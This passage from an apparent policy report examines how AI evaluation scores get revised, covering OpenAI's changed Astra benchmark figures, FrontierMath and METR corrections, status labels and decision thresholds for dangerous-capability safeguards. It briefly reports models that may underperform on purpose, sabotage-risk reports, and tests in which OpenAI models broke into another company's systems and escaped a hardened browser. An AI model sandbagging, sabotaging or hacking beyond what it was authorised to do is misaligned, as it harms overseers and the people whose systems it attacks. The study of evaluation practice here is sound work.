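| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

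The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up. Astra did this about a third as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the first figures and about a fifth as often in the later ones.

FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so Claude Fable 5.1's three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solved problems. Astra stayed at 40 solved problems, so its lead grew from four problems to eight, then fell to six. OpenAI usually takes other companies' scores from published leaderboards, so it may have copied the wrong entry. The first figure for Fable 5.1 matches the score of the older Claude Fable 5, though that could be a coincidence.

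An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. That explanation fits the smallest changes, such as a rise in Astra's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%, but is less convincing for Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points. For ExploitBench, OpenAI said the 11.5% came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy, and it was considering a return to 5.5%.

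One score had changed before the launch. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published post gave 99.99%. In ARC Prize's tests with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort. According to a disclaimer in the post, its scores were the best at any effort level, so OpenAI had probably just switched from the maximum-effort result to the high-effort one.

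Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, were more suspicious. They told Fortune that a company can quickly re-run a test under different conditions, and that higher scores help its marketing. They also criticized Astra's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, for giving hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't calculate a margin of error or judge whether chance could explain the difference between 4.2% and 2%.

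Choosing among repeated runs can inflate a score even if every run is sound. If chance moves each run by about 2 points (one standard deviation), a developer that publishes the best of three runs will overstate the model's average score by about 1.7 points. Anyone who publishes a score from a re-run should therefore report the number of runs and how they chose the published score.

The evidence that OpenAI manipulated its figures is weak, because the changes went in both directions. The new ExploitBench score made Astra's predecessor look better, and two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health test. But readers of the post couldn't tell whether OpenAI had fixed an error or selectively re-run tests. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late changes are common. He would like companies to report how the evaluation changed whenever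 they revise a score.

### The withdrawal of three manuscripts

OpenAI handled a mistake much more openly a month later. On October 6 it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI announced the withdrawals in a public history file and attached a notice explaining the flaw to each withdrawn manuscript. It also disclosed that it had revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions.

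OpenAI had also warned readers, in the introduction to the collection, that results without a computer-checkable proof might contain errors, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. The warning was useful because it separated the better-checked results from the rest. It didn't make the manuscripts provisional in this report's sense, since any unchecked proof might be wrong and OpenAI had not named any further work that it expected to change the manuscripts.

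A year earlier, according to The Decoder, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The claim was soon refuted, and he deleted the post. Deletion stops new readers from seeing a false claim, but people who have already seen it and come back to check find nothing that tells them it was wrong.

A change in a score is harder to report than a mistake in a proof, where anyone can point to the line with the wrong sign. But OpenAI explained its ExploitBench figure to a journalist within about a day, so it could have included that explanation in the post.

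Companies may worry that open corrections bring bad publicity. The withdrawal did make the news, but the quiet changes in September got a worse headline. A mathematicians' group criticized OpenAI on the day of the withdrawal, but its complaint was about the release of more than 700 documents at once, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that the error was unsurprising and that there would probably be more.

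Those two cases can't show that openness is the safer choice, though, because we only hear about the quiet changes that someone noticed. A company that thinks it won't be caught may still prefer silence. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce this problem, because a correction would no longer make one company look more careless than its rivals. Evaluators could also help by publishing the checks that found nothing wrong, since a long list of corrections would then look more like evidence of careful checking.

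### What a revision notice needs

A revision notice should start with the date, and with the time if there are several changes in a day, because the value alone may not identify the version. Astra's published hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, so someone who wrote down "4.2%" can't tell which version of the post they read.

The notice should give the cause, the old and new values, and the models and items affected. Readers need the list of models because a publisher may update some scores and not others. If OpenAI had changed the hallucination test but re-run it only on Astra, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would have used scores from two different versions of the test.

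Readers also need to know whether the publisher re-graded the stored responses or re-ran the model, since a re-run can change a score for reasons unrelated to the fix. A publisher can also recalculate a score without doing either, as METR did when it corrected its curve-fitting mistake.

The notice should next state whether any conclusion changes. Astra beat Fable 5.1 at mathematics under all three sets of figures, but the size of its lead changed. The notice should also link to the old results. For the Astra post, an internet archive kept them.

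Naming the affected items is difficult if the test is private, because describing a repaired question may reveal it. Epoch AI's changelog for FrontierMath gives only the number of problems corrected and removed. An evaluator could safely add each item's ID number and type of fault, such as "wrong answer" or "missing assumption".

The evaluator could also publish a fingerprint of each question, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes completely if the text changes. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) already uses such fingerprints to match questions in its shared database of evaluation results. Once the test is retired and the questions become public, anyone could confirm that they match the fingerprints. The evaluator should add a secret random string to the text before calculating the fingerprint, because otherwise someone who has seen a question could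 try likely answers until the fingerprint matched.

Until the evaluator publishes the questions, outsiders still have to trust that the repairs were right. On a small test, the new scores can also reveal results on individual problems. If an evaluator repairs a single problem and re-grades the old responses, every developer whose model gains a point learns that the model had solved it. Some companies also know more than others before any repair. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

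### A complete record

The FrontierMath correction is a good example to record in full because so much about it is public. The record below covers one model on the hardest group of problems.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Status of the old score | Corrected |
| Date | June 12, 2026, after a warning on May 11 |
| Cause | Errors in the problems, found by an AI-assisted review and a human review |
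| Items affected | 12 of 50 problems corrected and 7 removed; the private set went from 48 problems to 41 |
| Models affected | All models with a version 1 score |
| Old score | About 35% (about 17 of 48) |
| New score | About 73% (about 30 of 41) |
| Source of the new score | A re-run at maximum reasoning effort |
| Part of the change due to the repairs | Unknown |
| Effect on conclusions | Rankings are similar, but GPT-5.5 no longer fails most of the problems |
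| Old results | On the version 1 page, which is still online |

Readers had to collect most of these facts from a notice, two versions of the test's page, a newsletter and news reports. Even together, these sources don't show how much of the increase came from the repairs. Epoch AI could have measured this by re-running only the repaired problems with the old settings.

A record this long makes sense for an important score. For the dozens of other models on a leaderboard, one shared notice and a table of old and new values would be enough.

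### Five status labels

Many people will see only the score, so it needs a short label beside it. Five labels cover nearly all cases.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional | The publisher can name the work that it expects to change the result | A score published before the planned human check of its AI grader |
| Under review | There is specific evidence of a fault, and the publisher has not yet decided what to do | GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench |
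| Corrected | The old number was a mistake, and there is a new one | Claude Opus 4.6's first time horizon from METR |
| Superseded | The old number was right for its test, but the publisher now uses a newer test or method | Kimi K3.1 Pro's 55 on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index |
| Withdrawn | The publisher no longer stands behind the result and has no replacement | OpenAI's three mathematics manuscripts |

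A publisher will usually prefer "superseded" to "corrected" because it doesn't imply a mistake. "Superseded" is the right label if the publisher would still have published the old number after carrying out its own stated method perfectly on the first day. Otherwise, the right label is "corrected". Kimi's old number was superseded by this test. The first version of FrontierMath needs "corrected", because its method was to compare answers with correct ones, and doing that perfectly would have produced different scores. The new version also dropped some problems, but "corrected" is still the right label because readers most need to know that the old scores were wrong.

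A result labeled "provisional" or "under review" should include a date for the next update. Without one, a publisher could leave an embarrassing score under review indefinitely. Epoch AI's interim warning about FrontierMath lasted a month. If the work takes longer, the publisher can set a later date and explain why.

Contaminated scores are harder to label. A model that scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified did pass that share of the tasks, so the score isn't a mistake in the ordinary sense. If the publisher presented it as a measure of general programming ability and no longer believes it is one, "withdrawn" is the accurate label, but the record of what the model passed should stay available. If someone has only raised a reasonable suspicion of contamination, "under review" is better.

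The labels also don't cover every warning. For example, METR's notice that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable belongs with the margin of error.

Sometimes a publisher and a critic never agree. Batzner and colleagues discuss a hypothetical case in which an agent's developers complain that a leaderboard used an outdated harness, while another contributor wants to keep the score because it was the public record at the time. They propose keeping the score, marking it as disputed, linking to the argument and inviting the developers to submit a new result. That is sensible for a database that collects other people's scores and has no authority to settle the question, but an evaluator reviewing its own score has that authority and should reach a decision.

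### Changelogs and version numbers

Evaluators already publish partial revision notices. METR keeps a dated list of updates, but its entry for March 3, 2026 reads only "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." It doesn't give the old or new values or name the models. Epoch AI's changelog for FrontierMath gives the number of affected problems and a link to the old version, but no scores.

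A version number in a test's name is useful because it appears wherever the name does. Someone who reads "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)" in a launch post knows which set of problems the developer used. But the number has to change whenever the scores do. METR could have added a third digit to distinguish Claude Opus 4.6's estimates from before and after its March correction, but it kept the name "Time Horizon 1.1" for both.

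*Best Practice* (2026), a guide to AI testing from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, includes a version-numbering scheme that is also used in software. In a number like 1.2.3, the first digit changes with a significant redesign, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. Under this scheme, METR's corrected results would have been version 1.1.1.

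However, this scheme ranks changes by what the evaluator did, and a small repair can have a large effect. A one-line fix to a grader might double a score but change only the third digit of the version number, so readers used to ignoring that digit would miss it. Version numbers are therefore a good way to identify results but don't reliably show which changes matter.

An evaluator could reserve prominent notices for changes that move a score by more than a set amount, alter the order of leading models or affect a stated conclusion. If evaluators announced every change prominently, readers would soon stop paying attention. The 0.2-point rise in Astra's coding score needs only a line in a changelog.

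Giving prominent notice only of changes above a certain limit would work only if the evaluator set the limit in advance and measured each change from the last prominent notice. Otherwise, with a limit of two points, five increases of half a point would add 2.5 points without a prominent notice. The IMF warns statistical offices about small changes that add up in the same way. Even then, the limit won't suit everyone. A one-point change means little to most readers but could matter to a forecaster whose question depends on whether a model reaches 90%.

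### What current standards ask for

The guidance published so far covers running a test more fully than correcting its results. In January 2026, the American standards institute NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The comment period ended in March, and the NAAIMES guide still cited the draft in July.

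The NAAIMES guide, also voluntary, asks evaluators to ensure that "different versions of evaluations are clearly labelled using a consistent versioning scheme". It also asks them to keep full logs of what the model received and produced, the judge's decisions, the model version, the provider and the settings. An evaluator who later finds a faulty grader needs these logs to re-grade the old responses. The guide also asks evaluators to tag each run as a debugging, development or final run. If OpenAI had published such tags for Astra, readers could have seen whether it had chosen the best of several final runs.

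The guide tells evaluators to document any problems they find and "assess whether they warrant re-running affected portions of the evaluation". This advice appears in a section on debugging, which the guide treats as something done while the test is running. It has no section on how to correct a score after publication or whom to tell. According to the guide, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Reproducing a result depends on knowing the exact version of the test, but requiring reproducibility doesn't oblige evaluators to announce a correction.

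Batzner and colleagues give the most specific rules, for their database of results covering more than 22,000 models. They state that "Records are immutable once accepted", because changing a record would undermine any analysis that had used it. A correction is therefore a new record, with a `preceded_by` field that points to the old one. The old record stays, with a `superseded_by` field that points to the new one. If a record should never have been included, the maintainers keep it but add a retraction flag and a brief reason.

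These links let software find the current score, which a prose changelog doesn't. But the process is still a proposal, since the project has had no disputes over data yet. Under it, maintainers must give a reason when they retract a record but not when they correct one. It also uses "superseded" for corrected records, so a reader can't tell from the field name whether the old score was wrong or just outdated. Adding the five labels and a field for the cause would fix both problems.

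*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) introduces a tool that combines these records with information about the models and tests. (Anka Reuel, the first author, also criticized the Astra post.) The tool has an optional field that shows whether a model or benchmark is maintained, out of date or replaced by a newer version. The field describes the whole benchmark, so it can't show that one model's score was wrong.

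The larger obstacle is that publishers omit basic information even from results that need no correction. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of about 100,000 results lacked at least one setting that another person would need to repeat the test. When developers and outside parties reported the same result, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

They also found that only one party had published a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. If that party changes its score without announcing it, there is usually no second score to reveal the change. Archived copies are then the only evidence, and for most leaderboards no journalist is comparing those copies.

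### Who should tell people who used the old score

Many users copy a score once and never check it again, so they will miss a notice on the publisher's website. The publisher should also contact the users it knows about, and those users should contact anyone they passed the score to. For example, if a benchmark's makers find a wrong answer key, they should tell the evaluators who run the benchmark. The evaluators should then tell the developers whose scores change, and the developers should tell any customer or regulator to whom they submitted the old score.

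A company that publishes a rival's score has the same duty. When OpenAI lowered Claude Fable 5.1's mathematics score in its own post, Anthropic was most likely to know whether the new figure was right. Telling Anthropic first might have prevented the second change.

For ordinary benchmarks, the evaluator should tell all the developers and the public at the same time, because a company that heard early could prepare its marketing around the new ranking. For dangerous-capability evaluations, some people need to hear before the public does. If a test missed a serious hacking ability because of a setup error, for example, the evaluator should immediately tell the people responsible for the model's safeguards and the relevant government bodies, before writing a public notice. If the details would help attackers, the evaluator can publish them later.

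Publishers don't know everyone who uses their scores, so when a score changes, the old one will remain in places they don't know about. For example, the database that Batzner and colleagues maintain copies scores from Artificial Analysis and many leaderboards, and Reuel and colleagues' tool draws on that database. A score that Artificial Analysis corrects could stay wrong in both until somebody submits a new record. Publishing each score's status in machine-readable form would help, because the databases could check for changes every day.

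It would do much less for articles, screenshots and the training data of AI models. Scientific journals formally issue retraction notices, and even those don't reach everyone. An article in the AI Incident Database describes how researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Newer models may do better, but a benchmark score in an old news story usually has no notice for a model to find. For an important correction, the evaluator could search for the old number a few weeks later and write to the most widely read sites that still use it.

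## When should a decision rest on a result that may still change?

Even people who hear about every revision promptly may have to act before the next one arrives. A developer may have to choose safeguards for a new model while testers are still trying better harnesses, and a government may have to decide which companies to fund while the benchmark it relies on is changing. Waiting usually brings better information, but harm can happen in the meantime.

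### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Suppose a developer plans to add strong safeguards to a model if its score on a dangerous-capability evaluation reaches a threshold. The first score is just below the threshold. If the developer adds the safeguards and the final score stays below the threshold, the result is a false alarm that causes delays and lost business. If it doesn't add them and the final score reaches the threshold, the result is a miss that allows whatever harm the safeguards would have prevented.

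Let p be the probability that the final score crosses the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting now has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and waiting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore cheaper when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the developer should act when p, the probability that action is needed, is above 50%. If a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act when p is above 1/6, or about 17%.

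To estimate p, the developer needs some idea of how much such scores usually change. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the first estimate is 8. Suppose also that in past revisions, the natural log of the final score divided by the first estimate followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so about two-thirds of final scores were within a factor of 1.5 of the first estimate. For the score to reach 10, this log would have to be at least ln(10/8), or 0.22, which is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of that is about 29%. This is above 17%, so the developer should add the safeguards even though the final score will probably stay below the threshold.

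The same calculation in reverse gives the lowest first estimate that justifies acting. There is a 17% chance of a revision at least 0.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the trigger is

10 × e^(−0.97 × 0.4) ≈ 6.8.

If a false alarm costs $10 million and a miss costs $50 million, the expected cost is about $7.1 million for acting on the estimate of 8 and about $14.4 million for waiting. An immediate test that settled the question would be worth up to $7.1 million. A slow test is worth less, because the developer still has to decide what to do while it runs.

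### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time. The threshold for acting is 17% in every row except the last two, where it is 33% and 5%.

| Change to the example | Chance that the final value reaches 10 | Lowest first estimate that triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 6.8 |
| Standard deviation of 0.2 | 13% | 8.2 |
| Standard deviation of 0.8 | 39% | 4.6 |
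| Scores tend to rise (mean log revision of +0.2) | 48% | 5.6 |
| Scores tend to fall (mean log revision of −0.2) | 15% | 8.3 |
| A miss costs only twice as much as a false alarm | 29% | 8.4 |
| A miss costs 20 times as much | 29% | 5.1 |

A first estimate of 8 no longer justifies acting if the spread is small, if first scores tend to be too high, or if a miss is only twice as bad. So the developer needs at least rough evidence on all three.

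The estimate of spread rests on only seven log revisions, from METR's January 2026 update, which have a standard deviation of about 0.45. Even if they were an independent sample from a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.0, which would put the trigger anywhere from 7.5 down to 3.8. An estimate of 8 would justify acting across that whole range, but an estimate of 5 might not.

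The direction of future revisions is even harder to predict. METR raised its estimates for recent models in January 2026 and lowered them in March, so a developer that expected another increase after January would have been wrong.

People often disagree most about how bad each kind of error would be, but they may still support the same decision. With a 29% chance of crossing the threshold, acting has the lower expected harm whenever a miss is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is 5 times as bad and someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad can both support acting.

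Using the worst possible outcome as the cost of a miss greatly overstates that cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a model without adequate safeguards only makes such a disaster more likely. If the missing safeguards raise the chance of a $200 billion disaster by one percentage point, the expected cost of a miss is $2 billion. If a false alarm costs $100 million, the bar for action is about 5%. Using the full $200 billion would lower it to 0.05%, and almost any model would trigger action.

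The rule also treats every score above the threshold as equally dangerous. But a model that scores 10.1 is hardly more dangerous than one that scores 9.9, so a developer with good estimates of the harm at each score should use those instead.

### Judging past decisions on the figures available at the time

Central banks have long had to act on figures that later change. A well-known guide for them is Taylor's rule, which recommends an interest rate of

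i = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2,

where π is inflation and y is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy is producing more or less than it can sustain. Suppose inflation is 5% and the bank's economists estimate a gap of −4%. The rule then recommends a rate of 6.5%. If later data show that there was no gap, the recommendation becomes 8.5%. A bank that followed the rule exactly would appear, in the revised data, to have set its rate two points too low.

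Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, found that the interest rates Taylor's rule recommended from the data available at the time differed considerably from those it recommended after the data were revised. Economists who used revised data to work out how the Federal Reserve made its decisions were therefore misled. An earlier version of the paper, Orphanides (1998), found that the recommendations were still changing substantially a year after the quarter in question, so a short wait would not have solved the problem.

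Judging decisions by the information available at the time can change the verdict on a whole period. Some economists had blamed the high inflation of the 1970s on a Federal Reserve that responded too weakly when it expected prices to rise. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, tested this using the information the Fed's policymakers had at the time, from 1966 to 1995. They had reacted strongly to inflation forecasts both before and after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. That is good evidence against the accusation, but it doesn't show that policy before 1979 was good, because policymakers can respond sensibly to their figures and still rely too heavily on figures that are often wrong.

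Rules can still be useful when their inputs are unreliable. Teryoshin (2023), in *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy*, compared actual interest rates in nine countries with the rates that several rules would have given using the data available at the time. Countries had more stable economies, especially in inflation, when policy was closer to the rules. Part of this link may exist because rules are easier to follow in calm times.

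Decision-makers can also choose figures that are revised less. McKenzie (2006), in *Undertaking Revisions and Real-Time Data Analysis using the OECD Main Economic Indicators*, found that first estimates of monthly growth in industrial production and retail sales changed by about two-thirds of their value within a year, averaged across countries. Revisions this large made many countries' first estimates nearly useless, and McKenzie recommended more robust measures. The study also found no sign that countries that took longer to publish industrial production figures published more accurate ones, so waiting helps only if someone uses the time to collect better data.

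Decisions about AI should be judged by the same standard. If a company made plans in late February 2026 based on Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, critics should judge those plans against METR's first estimate, not the corrected one. They should also blame a company that skipped its tests, even if it was lucky. Critics can do this only if companies save the results they used and their estimates of the probability and the costs.

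Whether a past decision was reasonable is also a different question from whether it should stand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to review certain decisions to use new models internally, including whether they "appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information". That wording combines the two questions. A decision can have been reasonable in March and still need reversing in June, and a company will find it easier to admit that a decision needs reversing if this doesn't imply that making it was a mistake.

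### Margins in the developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI's framework treats any single round of capability testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI tries to reduce the elicitation gap by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the highest settings and best harnesses available. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI can use a cautious upper estimate of its ability instead of the measured score.

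The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards before any formal finding if a model "appears likely" to cross one. That sounds like a bar of about 50%, which would be right only if a miss were no worse than a false alarm.

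In practice, OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, calls for "appropriate safety margins". It gives the example that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The two standards differ greatly, since the model in the worked example is unlikely to cross the threshold, but nobody could rule it out. OpenAI doesn't give a number for either standard, so outsiders can't tell how small a chance it would ignore.

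Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that evaluations would give a warning well before a larger model became dangerous. According to the company's public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it dropped the buffer in 2024 because its methods could not predict the buffer confidently. A May 2025 version of the policy instead allowed the company to use standard safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This standard is easier to meet honestly but much harder for an outsider to check.

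Anthropic's recent practice is closer to the decision rule. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Writing an unnecessary report does little harm compared with missing a real danger, so it makes sense to write one even when the probability of danger is fairly low.

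In November 2026 Anthropic acted on a forecast. Under its policy, the threshold for automated research is met if the company observes AI doubling the rate of progress *or expects* it to. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible and together give readers more information than a single yes or no would.

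### When do developers test again?

Testing too often can make results less reliable if it rushes the work. Anthropic originally evaluated its models at least every three months, but it extended the interval to six months in 2024 to avoid rushing. Some of its early evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step. When a rushed test misses what a model can do, later revisions vary more, so the developer needs a larger margin.

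Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. As written, these triggers don't cover the discovery that an old test of a released model was faulty. Anthropic could wait until the next regular report to address the fault, although nothing in the policy stops it from acting sooner.

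To follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, OpenAI promises to update its risk report for a model covered by the AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training, new uses of the model and serious incidents, but a serious correction to an evaluation should also qualify.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it can skip the update if a model's capabilities "have not materially changed". This exception fits revised results badly, because a better harness could show that a model is twice as good at hacking as the first test suggested even though the model itself hasn't changed. The general promise to reopen a judgment should still apply. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* likewise describes a commitment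 to reassess safeguards when new evidence emerges. Both companies could remove the doubt by listing a material revision of an evaluation result as a trigger.

### OpenAI's early decision on Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how acting on a first result can work. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded on August 6, after a few days of evaluations, that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. It announced this the next day, while testing continued. It isolated the model's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security rules. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organizations.

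The response to the preliminary result took substantial computing power and delayed work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A significant number of projects involving Astra were still on hold on August 18. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run, but not all of this disruption was due to the preliminary result. The training pause followed a recent hacking test in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

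Meanwhile, OpenAI checked whether the first scores were too high. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model two days later with stronger safeguards (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

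The early decision was therefore not a false alarm, but it would have been reasonable even if Astra had turned out to be less capable. A developer that acts whenever the chance is above 17% should expect most alarms just above that threshold to be false, and a developer that never has a false alarm has probably set its threshold too high.

The precautions can also harm people outside the company. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix security flaws. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security. If attackers can use other models, delaying defenders harms security, and that harm belongs in F.

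### Decisions that can't be reversed

OpenAI could undo most of the steps it took in August. If later tests had shown that Astra was well below the Critical level, the company could have restarted the paused work and reduced the monitoring. When a decision can be reversed like this, being too cautious or not cautious enough lasts only until the next good test.

Releasing a model's weights is different because nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded. If a later test shows that the model is dangerous, the developer can't undo the release. Waiting a month for a model that turns out to be safe loses only one month of the benefits of release, so much weaker evidence of danger is enough to justify a delay.

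The relevant "final" score is also higher and less certain. After a release, anyone can fine-tune the model or build a better harness for it, so what matters is the best performance that anyone will ever get from it. Suppose the threshold is still 10, but scores are likely to rise by about 35% (a mean log revision of 0.3), with a standard deviation of 0.6. If releasing a dangerous model costs 50 times as much as an unnecessary delay, the bar is about 2% and the trigger falls to

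10 × e^(−0.3 − 2.06 × 0.6) ≈ 2.2.

On these assumptions, a model with a first estimate of 5, half the threshold, would be safe to release only after much better tests. The numbers are invented, but a real release would also need a margin below the threshold. OpenAI's framework takes account of both problems. It treats the release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and it gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should try before such a release.

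Waiting also has less benefit if an equally dangerous model is already available for download, because another release then adds less harm and M is smaller. A developer should check this carefully, since every company after the first could use the argument to justify its own release.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can reverse the release, but not necessarily the harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse of such models is a relatively minor concern, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for harms that build up gradually but weaker for a single large attack, which could be over before anyone noticed a pattern. OpenAI tracks risks partly because their harm would be immediate or impossible to repair, and withdrawing the model after such harm may not help much.

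### Would a wide margin make every model a trigger?

One objection is that the bar is so low, and the spread so wide, that every new model would require the strongest safeguards. Companies would then stop taking the trigger seriously or define it more loosely.

For the most capable models, a margin mainly makes the trigger apply sooner. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If a dangerous ability grew at the same rate, lowering the trigger from 10 to 6.8 would bring action forward by about two and a half months. Lowering it to 3.8, as the widest plausible spread would require, would bring action forward by about six months. Acting earlier is a real burden on developers, but they would have had to build the same safeguards soon anyway.

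The objection is more serious for a smaller model that stays at 7, since its developer might maintain expensive safeguards for years without the model ever being dangerous. If more careful testing cut the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.2, the trigger would rise from 6.8 to 8.2 and the developer could remove the safeguards. This gives developers a good reason to pay for better tests, as long as the margin depends on how much past results have changed and not on how cautious someone felt when setting it.

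Developers can also match the response to the probability. A 5% chance might justify more testing, and a 20% chance might justify monitoring and restricted access. OpenAI's process already includes a version of this. Quick automated tests come first, and a high score can lead to slower work by experts and outside testers. OpenAI notes that some of these tests can help rule out a capability but can't establish that a model has it. Frequent alarms from such tests are acceptable because each one leads to a closer look rather than directly to the strongest safeguards.

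A graded response still needs a clear standard at each step. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for not making clear how much assurance its safeguards against misuse must provide. Without a clear standard, a company could declare that many models have crossed a threshold and then accept weak safeguards for all of them.

### South Korea's national model program

Sometimes the decision is a choice between candidates, with no threshold to meet. In South Korea's government program to develop national AI models, Motif Technologies had the highest score of the participating teams on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. But the experts and users who evaluated the models rated it lower than its rivals, and the government eliminated it in the second round, as 장 reports. In the dispute that followed, some people in the industry argued that benchmark scores alone can't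 show how useful a model is, while others argued that benchmarks are still needed for an objective comparison.

When choosing between ranked teams, it matters most whether a revision could change their order. Suppose one team leads another by 2 points, and past revisions have changed the gap between two such teams by about 3 points (one standard deviation). The next revision then has about a 25% chance of reversing their order. The first-placed team is still the better choice on that evidence, but its lead is too uncertain to outweigh clear differences on other criteria.

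The government had good reason not to rely on the index alone, since a new version can change the ranking. 장 also describes companies that sell data and training methods designed to raise scores on particular benchmarks, so a high score on public questions may well fall when the questions change. None of this shows that Motif trained its model that way or would have lost its lead on a later version.

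Basing a decision on several criteria limits the effect of revising any one of them. If an index counts for 40% of the total score, a five-point revision to the index moves the total by two points. But the other criteria, such as expert and user judgments, can be wrong too.

Elimination is also harder to undo than a provisional ranking, because a team that loses its funding may break up. A government could reduce the problem by announcing, before the competition starts, which version of the index it will use. It could also set a short period for challenges and state what kind of correction would reopen the result. A repaired answer key should reopen it if the repair changes the order of the teams, but a new version of the index with different tests should not, because the teams were not competing on it.

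### Forecasts based on METR's trend

Many forecasts of future AI start from METR's time horizons and extend the trend. If the current horizon is h, the doubling time is d and the forecaster wants to know when models will reach a horizon of H, the wait is

d × log₂(H / h).

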